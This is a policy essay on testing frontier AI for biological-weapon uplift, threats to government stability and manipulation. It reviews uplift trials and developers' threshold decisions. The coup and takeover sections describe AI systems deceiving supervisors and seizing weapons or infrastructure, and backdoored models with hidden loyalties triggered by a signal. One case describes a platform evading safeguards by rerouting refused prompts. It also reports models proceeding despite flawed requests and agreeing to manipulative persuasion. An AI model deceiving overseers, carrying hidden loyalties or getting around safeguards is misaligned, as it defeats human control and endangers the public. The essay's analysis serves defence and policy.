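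Other tests let the model work as an agent, writing code and using software over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets agents three tasks that combine biology and programming, including writing code for laboratory robots and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. The researchers also ran code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, which assembled DNA correctly. A robot could supply some of the manual skill that novices lack, although someone would still have to obtain and maintain it.

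### Probing by experts

In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate how useful that help would be to an attacker. As in other capability tests, they usually use a version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its own specialists and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte. They reported that the model made expert research faster and broader, and two biologists rated it as at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Several said it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand". They also found serious weaknesses. The model proposed elaborate designs instead of simpler ones that were more likely to work, its first plans were too optimistic, and it invented citations and data. It often identified a scientific flaw in a request but went ahead anyway.

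Because experts can catch invented figures that a novice might spend weeks acting on, their high ratings are good evidence that a model helps experts but much weaker evidence that it helps novices. Low ratings would show only that these particular experts got little out of the model in the time they had.

Expert probing also has no control group, so reviewers' ratings depend on their guesses about how far they would have got without the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell directly whether the model's designs would work, because nobody builds them.

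### Planning trials

A planning trial adds a control group. Some participants write a plan using only the internet, others can also use a model, and graders mark both sets of plans. The table shows the main trials with human participants, including laboratory trials. Most come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Year | Participants | Trial | Result |
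|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Played the part of attackers, with the internet alone or with a model as well | No significant difference |
| 2024 | 30 experts | Anthropic's trial of Claude 3, covering several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Anthropic's trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control group's result with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
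| 2025 | 8 people | Anthropic's laboratory trial | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people | Pilot laboratory trial | The group with AI did better, but the trial was too small to be conclusive |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | No significant difference in finishing the core tasks |

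The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and one group could use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. The institute found no comparable trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The 2.53 figure is a ratio of marks, so it doesn't measure how much more likely a plan is to succeed. If a plan that earns 25% of the marks and one that earns 63% both leave out the same essential step, both will fail. A high result shows that a model helps people find and organise information. A low result is some reassurance about the planning stage, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would help someone with laboratory work.

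In one of several newer exercises Anthropic ran with Mythos 5, five teams tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquiring materials and producing the agent. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. These results suggest that the model is weakest at the stages where an attacker most needs practical skill, though the teams were partly judging their own progress.

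A second exercise had the beneficial goal of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

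Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model can replace rare expertise. But every team had the model, so graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it against teams without the model. Each side also had only three teams, so one or two unusually good ones could have produced the result even if specialists still had an advantage on average.

The trial with 57 novices had a clearer comparison. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the trial covered eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices did all the work on a computer. If that advantage carried over to physical work, novices with a model should also do much better in a laboratory.

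### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models had no safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests.

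Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone towards five goals that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use in gene therapy. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

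The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

These percentages represent four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

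The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. They calculated that, at the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

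Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. Because they did this analysis after the main result, it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

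The chat records suggest that the models didn't help more because they often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, although they could give good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what a healthy sample or a steady technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

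The trial could overestimate or underestimate the danger. It did not require participants to find a laboratory and buy materials without attracting attention, as real novices would have to. But determined attackers might become better at using models than volunteers with four hours of training, and they could use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

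Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial comparable to this one using a 2026 model. The September 2026 review still relied on this trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory, and the trial with 57 novices also used 2025 models. The public evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from question sets and developers' own exercises.

### When small gains multiply

A gain of 1.4 times sounds modest, but an attacker has to succeed at several tasks. If AI made each of five successive tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise by

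1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4 times.

Raising the ends of the credible interval to the fifth power gives 0.74^5 ≈ 0.2 and 2.62^5 ≈ 123. On this calculation, the whole sequence could be anywhere from about one-fifth to more than 100 times as likely to succeed with AI as without it.

This calculation depends on the strong assumptions that the gain is the same for every task and that it applies equally to people who have already passed the earlier ones. The range from 0.2 to 123 also holds only if the estimate is wrong in the same direction, and by the same amount, for all five tasks. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out and the range would be roughly 1.3 to 22. The correct range is probably between these two in width, because the tasks share some sources of error.

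The upper figure is impossible for the tasks in this trial. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, and 2.62 times that is about 145%. Large multiples are only possible for tasks at which people usually fail.

If a gain of 1.4 times on each of the three core tasks compounded fully, the total gain would be about 2.7 times. Using their own model, Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason for the gap is that the same people tend to succeed at each task. Someone careful enough to grow cells is also more likely to produce the virus, with or without AI.

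The trial's five tasks also weren't consecutive steps. The first was basic practice in measuring liquids, the last was a measurement, and participants could work on several at once. The figure of 5.4 is best understood as a warning that a small gain at each stage could matter, rather than an estimate of how much more dangerous AI has made novices.

### Deciding on mixed evidence

Suppose a standard sets its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success. If a model fails only when evaluators show that it crosses the threshold, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial would pass, because the researchers didn't show any significant benefit. Under a stricter rule, a model fails unless evaluators can rule out a doubling. The same models would then fail on the same data, because the interval for the main result reaches 2.62.

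The choice between the two rules matters more when trials are small. A trial with ten people will rarely find a significant difference, so the first rule would give developers a reason to keep their trials small. Under the second rule, only a precise result can clear the model, so developers have a reason to run larger trials.

Anthropic used something close to the second rule in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with known weapons, so it released that model with stronger safeguards.

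Anthropic treated Mythos 5 similarly in June 2026. It wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. The tests were consistent with the model giving specific information that would save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic therefore assumed that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, and said it would need compelling evidence to decide otherwise. It applied filters, controls on who could get exemptions from them, and security measures against theft of the model.

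Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, although the evidence was again mixed. The crop exercise, the experts' ratings, and a test of predicting whether modified proteins would form the shell of a harmless virus all suggested that the model could sometimes replace a world-leading specialist. But reviewers rarely saw an idea they considered new, and the model tended to go along with a user's flawed plan. Anthropic judged these weaknesses serious enough to keep the model below the threshold, but admitted that this was much less clear than for earlier models.

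If Anthropic had required compelling evidence that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, as it did for CB-1, the model might have counted as crossing that threshold too. The company can reply that the model's weaknesses are positive evidence that it falls short, and that Anthropic acted on the remaining doubt anyway. It gave Fable 5 new filters that block advanced biology requests and send them to a less capable model, and it planned to give vetted researchers access to the full version. These measures make the label less important for public safety, but under a legal standard that blocked release at CB-2, the label would determine whether the model could be released.

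Anthropic's later decisions followed the same pattern. It placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave that model the same rating. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests, and several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so its June and September decisions may not have used quite the same threshold.

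OpenAI was more direct about cyberattacks, stating in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cyber capabilities. This means that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems. Evaluators can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it gets in. They can't do the same with a biological weapon, so developers are more likely to say that they can't rule out a biological risk.

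Cautious filters can also block requests from honest researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because too many of them were harmless, but continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer that assumes the worst about its model's capabilities can block fewer harmless requests by improving its filters, without having to prove that the model is safe.

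### Evidence from real use

In September 2026, Anthropic described activity it had disrupted since December 2025, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts of the working scientists involved but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported.

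*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The company was concerned because it linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The request also came through a platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed any prompt Claude rejected to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator later regained access with new identities.

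In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early when it arises naturally, but it could also help someone create one. The filters kept the scientist from using Anthropic's most capable models, so the scientist used weaker ones.

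Anthropic also found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). Some or all of the 35 may have been legitimate, and the count leaves out attackers who used another company's model or none, so it doesn't measure the number of attempted attacks. It does show that research of this kind is common enough on one company's service that a filter has to classify difficult cases every day.

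Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, as well as the techniques involved. Leong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company was worried about jeopardising legitimate research. That concern is reasonable, since nobody has established that the scientists did anything wrong. Publishing the techniques could also help an attacker. But without these details, an independent biologist can't judge whether the work was suspicious, or whether Claude gave any help that a colleague or a textbook couldn't have.

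Anthropic said it had shared its findings with government authorities and, where appropriate, with other AI companies, which may be able to investigate further. The company has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but its account is somewhat more credible because it includes failures, such as the operator who came back.

The cases also fit poorly with thresholds that concern novices. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright for a bioweapon, and that the danger comes from specialised help in small steps. Trained scientists are best able to use such help, and the bird flu case shows that they may get it from an older model that passed its tests long ago.

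## What counts as a threat to government stability

Tegmark also wants companies to show that their systems could not overthrow the US government. This harm is harder to define than a biological attack. Releasing a pathogen is clearly an attack, but people often disagree about whether a change of power is a coup, and whoever holds power has a strong interest in the answer.

A threat to government stability is a risk that a person, a group or an AI system will overthrow, disable or capture a government by unlawful means. Criticising a government or voting it out doesn't count. Capture means that courts, legislatures and elections still exist but can no longer restrain or remove the people in control. Capture can happen without violence, so it may fall below SB 53's casualty threshold.

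### Four routes

AI could contribute to such an event in four main ways.

| Route | Who acts | Means | When the harm becomes hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI system, against the wishes of its developer and users | Deceives its supervisors, directs people remotely, or takes control of weapons and infrastructure | When nobody who wants to shut it down still can |
| AI-enabled coup | A person or faction, possibly already in office | Uses AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose help a coup normally requires | When the AI systems control so much force that people's refusal to cooperate no longer matters |
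| Disabling cyberattack | A foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system | Shuts down the government's payments, communications or military command | When someone else takes over before the government recovers |
| Mass manipulation | A party, a government or another group, at home or abroad | Deceives people on a large scale about an election or an emergency | When the winner takes office and gains control of the courts or the next election |

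The routes can overlap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, points out that cyberattacks on an automated military would be unusually attractive to an enemy because they could let the attacker take control of the country's forces as well as disable them. Most cyberattacks are much less serious. If one stops a government from paying its staff for a week, the government is still in charge and can repair the damage.

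*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares an AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile. On 11 September of that year, the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. His coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but that support didn't protect him once the armed forces turned against him. The paper suggests that an autonomous AI system could one day orchestrate a similar coup remotely, with few warning signs.

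The comparison with Chile leaves out a difficult step, because the Chilean plotters already commanded soldiers, while an AI system would first have to get control of people or weapons. Chileans elected a president again in 1989, 16 years after the coup, but a takeover by AI could be harder to undo because machines might not grow old, quarrel or change sides as a dictatorship's human supporters do.

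Mass manipulation is the easiest route to define too broadly. The European Union treats harmful manipulation as a separate risk, but manipulation threatens a government only if it affects who governs or whether the government can function. A fake broadcast in which the president appears to resign could threaten a government if army units believed it and stood down, while a false rumour about a minister's holiday could not.

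### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the case for taking the second route seriously. It argues that anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and workers can stay at home. Even dictators depend on this cooperation, and advanced AI could make it unnecessary.

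The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Ordinary companion chatbots are far less capable. The three researchers think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to plot a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers.

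One threat is that institutions will use AI systems that are loyal to a single person. Suppose a general needs ten officers for a coup, and each has a 20% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If ten copies of one AI model replace the officers, they will probably all make the same decision. If that model has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten copies go along is about 80%. If it has been trained to obey the general, they will almost certainly all go along.

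These figures are invented, and the same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. If the model reliably refused unlawful orders, the general could not recruit any of the ten copies. Automating an army therefore makes a coup easier or harder depending on whether its systems refuse such orders.

Another danger is hidden loyalty, where a model seems to work for everyone but secretly serves one person or group. Someone could give it a backdoor by training it to behave normally until it meets a particular signal. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a military drone that works properly in every test but refuses to attack when it recognises an enemy's markings. The paper ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the more difficult attacks and damage to a model's performance among the easier ones. It rates attacks by insiders as moderately likely, since they already know the developer's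 systems and the gaps in its monitoring. It warns that a sudden jump in capabilities could tempt a company's own executives.

The last danger is that a few people will have exclusive access to very strong capabilities. How much this matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If capabilities double every year, a project with a six-month lead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, which makes the project 64 times as capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that when growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if every project follows the same growth path.

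A safety standard that applies only before public release would not cover this last danger. A developer that wants to use its best model to seize power has no reason to release it, so it would never have to test it. To cover this case, legislators would have to require tests before a company uses a powerful model internally.

### Objections to the argument

The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable, and on governments giving it control of weapons and essential offices. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, would doubt both. Armies could also keep people in the most important positions. But an army that has replaced its officers with AI will struggle to bring them back, so legislators have reason to set rules for military AI before they know whether the forecast is right.

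A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who attempts such a coup may lose control of it. They would have to trust AI systems to take power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could then keep the power for itself. The commenter also noted that if the AI systems did hand over the country as instructed, this would be evidence that developers had learned to make AI do what people want.

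Developers can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by making models more obedient, but a perfectly obedient model would also help a person trying to seize power. A standard that covers both threats has to reward models for following instructions in general and for refusing instructions to seize power.

Someone has to decide which instructions to an AI count as a threat to government stability. A government could claim to be preventing coups while it fills the oversight body with its allies or orders developers to make military AI obey only the president. Splitting this authority among the legislature, the courts and outside experts would reduce the danger, although the same leader could pressure all of them.

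A loyalty is also hard to separate from an ordinary company policy. Many newspapers avoid criticising their owners, and a company's chatbot might avoid criticising the company. *AI Integrity* argues that human organisations already blur the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty, and that autonomous AI systems could erase it. A standard could count a loyalty as a threat only if it would lead the model to help someone gain or keep power unlawfully. A chatbot's failure to criticise its maker would then be a matter for consumer protection.

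### Hard cases

Suppose a trade union asks a chatbot to help write a call for a general strike, hoping the government will resign. Drafting the call is political speech, and a government that resigns under pressure has left office lawfully. This remains true if the strike breaks a labour law, because workers who stay at home have not seized anything. But if the organisers asked for help disabling the power grid's computers, they would be asking for help with a cyberattack.

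A standard can't define "unlawful" as whatever the ruler's law forbids, because many dictatorships ban opposition parties and independent newspapers, and almost any useful help for a dissident would be illegal there. Since these countries have no constitutional government, a model doesn't threaten one by helping someone there avoid surveillance, translate a leaflet or organise a march.

The right response is harder to decide if the dissidents want help planning an armed uprising. They may be morally justified, but the model can't check who is asking, and a plan for capturing a capital could work just as well against a democracy. A standard could reasonably require the model to refuse such requests in every country. That would protect some tyrants, but dissidents could still use the model for nearly everything else they do.

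An elected leader who ignores a court already runs the government, and so isn't trying to overthrow it. A February 2025 opinion piece on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, described a dispute in the United States over whether the government had obeyed court orders. The government said in legal filings that it had, while people waiting for money or trying to return to their government jobs testified that it had not. The piece reported that many experts were calling the situation a power grab, a constitutional crisis or even a coup.

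An AI developer shouldn't have to settle whether such events are a coup if legal experts can't agree, but some requests are clearer than others. A model that helps a president's lawyers write an appeal is doing ordinary legal work, while one that helps invent records to convince a judge that the government has complied is helping the president escape the court's control. The danger would be much greater if AI systems ran the agencies and kept carrying out the president's orders after a final ruling, because courts rely on officials to follow their rulings over the president's orders. Disobeying one ruling doesn't amount to capturing the government unless nobody can enforce any ruling against the leader.

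A candidate who wins an election by honest persuasion is not a threat to government stability, even if an AI model makes the campaign so persuasive that the other side has no chance. The candidate might use the model to write better speeches and answer every voter's questions truthfully. The loser may have good reason to demand fairer campaign rules, but voters still chose based on true information.

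A political campaign that uses a model to run thousands of accounts posing as voters' neighbours is deceiving voters about who is talking to them, even if everything the accounts write about policy is true. Using the model to tell the opponent's supporters to vote on the wrong day is a clearer case. The standard should therefore be whether the model is used to deceive voters, not how many minds it changes.

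### How China tests for subversion

The Chinese government already has a standard that treats threats to the state as a harm to test for. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. It requires companies to assess their services and submit the results when they file the services with the authorities. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

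Both versions list 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and undermining national unity and social stability. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and "false and harmful information" are in the same group.
- Nine concern discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
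- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Assessors choose at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand. They also run automated checks on samples of at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

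A separate test measures refusals, using at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The company writes the questions, and assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

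These pass rates give weak protection against any single risk because they combine the results for all risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 on subversion, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 but passed the rest would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concern subversion, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would score 96%.

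A company could include far more questions on subversion than the minimum, and officials could object to a bad answer whatever the overall score. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that published the English translations, also says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

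China's standard also restricts political content in training data, much as Tegmark proposed leaving advanced virology out of a general model's training data. Companies may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of it contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which includes the material on subversion. Under the 2024 version, companies were also supposed to take measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

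By contrast, TC260 mentioned biological and chemical weapons only in a general instruction to pay attention to such risks, and set no test questions for them. It also told companies whose services are suitable for minors to let parents set limits to prevent addiction. The standard thus covers both children and the state, but Chinese officials wrote detailed tests for political speech before they wrote any for weapons.

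### Whether "stability" protects whoever holds power

Critics of a government stability category can cite China's list as good evidence. Its tests mostly examine what a model writes, not whether it could help anyone carry out a coup. An answer that recommends competitive elections could count as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and an accurate account of official corruption could count as harming the national image. None of the eight political items mentions an unlawful seizure of power by people already in office.

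One clause in the newer version, GB/T 45654, fits the narrower idea of a threat much better. It requires companies to inspect models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. These inspections could help reveal a hidden loyalty, whichever side it served, without anyone having to judge a political opinion.

The Chinese government censored political speech long before it wrote rules for chatbots, so its standard doesn't show that a similar category would lead to censorship elsewhere. American courts would probably block an exact copy of it. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the Supreme Court has protected even speech that advocates breaking the law, unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. But a company that wants to avoid trouble may make its chatbot refuse far more than a court would let the government ban.

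The word "stability" also appears in documents with very different aims. The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists "societal stability" among the things at risk, along with civil liberties and democratic governance. The surrounding text makes the purpose fairly clear, but a regulator applying the word "stability" alone could treat a large peaceful protest as a failure of the standard.

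### Two ways to repair the definition

One fix is to define the harm as unlawfully seizing or disabling constitutional government. This definition excludes criticism, electoral defeat and nearly everything on China's political list. It also covers methods nobody has thought of yet, because it describes the result rather than the method.

The disputed words are "unlawful" and "constitutional". A dictatorship may have a constitution, so the definition should cover only governments that citizens can remove through elections and challenge in independent courts. People will still disagree about real events, as they did over the American court orders, but evaluators can test a model before release using invented scenarios with clear facts, such as one in which a general loses an election and asks for help arresting the legislature.

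This repair would also miss a leader who controls the legislature, extends his own term through a valid law, and then appoints friendly judges. Each step might be lawful, even though together they amount to capture of the government. An AI regulator probably shouldn't try to cover such cases, since it would have to rule on which lawful reforms are bad for democracy. A definition broad enough to include these cases could also include a reform that merely annoyed the people in power.

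The other way to fix the rule is to name the four routes and drop the word "stability". Developers would know more precisely what to examine, and evaluators could design a different test for each route. A regulator would also find it harder to stretch the rule to cover an unwelcome strike or newspaper article.

But a list of routes can become outdated, and the routes themselves can still be worded too vaguely. If the manipulation route included anything that "corrupts public order", it would be almost as vague as China's items on social stability and false information. It should cover only large-scale deception meant to change or cancel the result of an election, or stop a government from functioning. Without that limit, an official could apply the route to a false post that led to a protest, or to a true one that the official called false.

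The two repairs work best together. The law would define the harm as the unlawful seizure or disabling of constitutional government and name the four routes to it that developers must test. The regulator could add a new route only by showing that it led to the same harm. The law would explicitly exempt criticism, peaceful protest, strikes and honest campaigning, even when they bring down a government.

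The definition should also explicitly cover people who already hold office. Otherwise a president who used AI to cancel an election could argue that he hadn't seized power, and the standard would exempt some of the people whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider most likely to stage a coup.

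## How threats to government stability could be tested

Evaluators cannot let a model try to overthrow a real government, so they test parts of the task, such as changing people's minds or breaking into a simulated network. Tests for cyberattacks are the most developed, while testing whether a model could help people carry out a coup has barely begun.

### Manipulation

Researchers at Oxford, two other universities and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, have compared AI systems with highly skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes their four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers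 didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
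| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

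The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

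The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

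Evaluators who test only the standard version of a model may underestimate how persuasive a campaign with some technical skill could make it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to each person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

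To see what such effects could do to an election, suppose a country has a million voters and a campaign uses AI to talk to 5% of them. If the conversations move 4% of those people to the campaign's side, and one third of the change lasts until polling day, the campaign gains

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 670 votes.

If only 14% of the change lasts, as in the follow-up survey, the gain is 280 votes. These are invented figures, and the sum leaves out a good deal:

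- A shift of 4 points on an opinion scale is not the same as 4% of people changing their votes. Everyone might move from 60 to 64 and vote exactly as before.
- A voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 670 switches change the margin by 1,340. That would decide a very close election and no other.
- The rival campaign can use the same AI, and much of the effect may cancel out.
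- A campaign could talk to each voter many times. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up or whether people start to ignore them.
- Participants in the experiments were paid to keep talking. Most voters won't give a stranger 14 minutes.

The calculation also doesn't show how much of the gain is uplift. At 14 minutes each, 50,000 conversations take about 11,700 hours, or a year's work for six full-time staff. An ordinary campaign could manage that without AI, although its staff would probably be less persuasive. AI makes a much larger difference if the campaign wants to talk to half the electorate, but the campaign would then have to find half a million people willing to talk.

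Above all, the sum doesn't distinguish deception from lawful persuasion, so a test needs to measure the method as well as the effect. Google DeepMind's researchers try to do this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) by measuring how far a model changes people's beliefs and decisions (efficacy) separately from how often it uses manipulative techniques (propensity). The experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and some decisions have real stakes. Google had already published results from an earlier version of these tests in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

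Tests can measure how often a model manipulates people and how effectively it does so, and the two results can point to different remedies. A model that often manipulates people without being asked needs better training, even if it is bad at manipulation. If a model manipulates only on request, but very effectively, it needs safeguards against the people making the requests.

Evaluators can test those safeguards by asking a model to argue for something terrible. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request, and the researchers didn't need to trick it.

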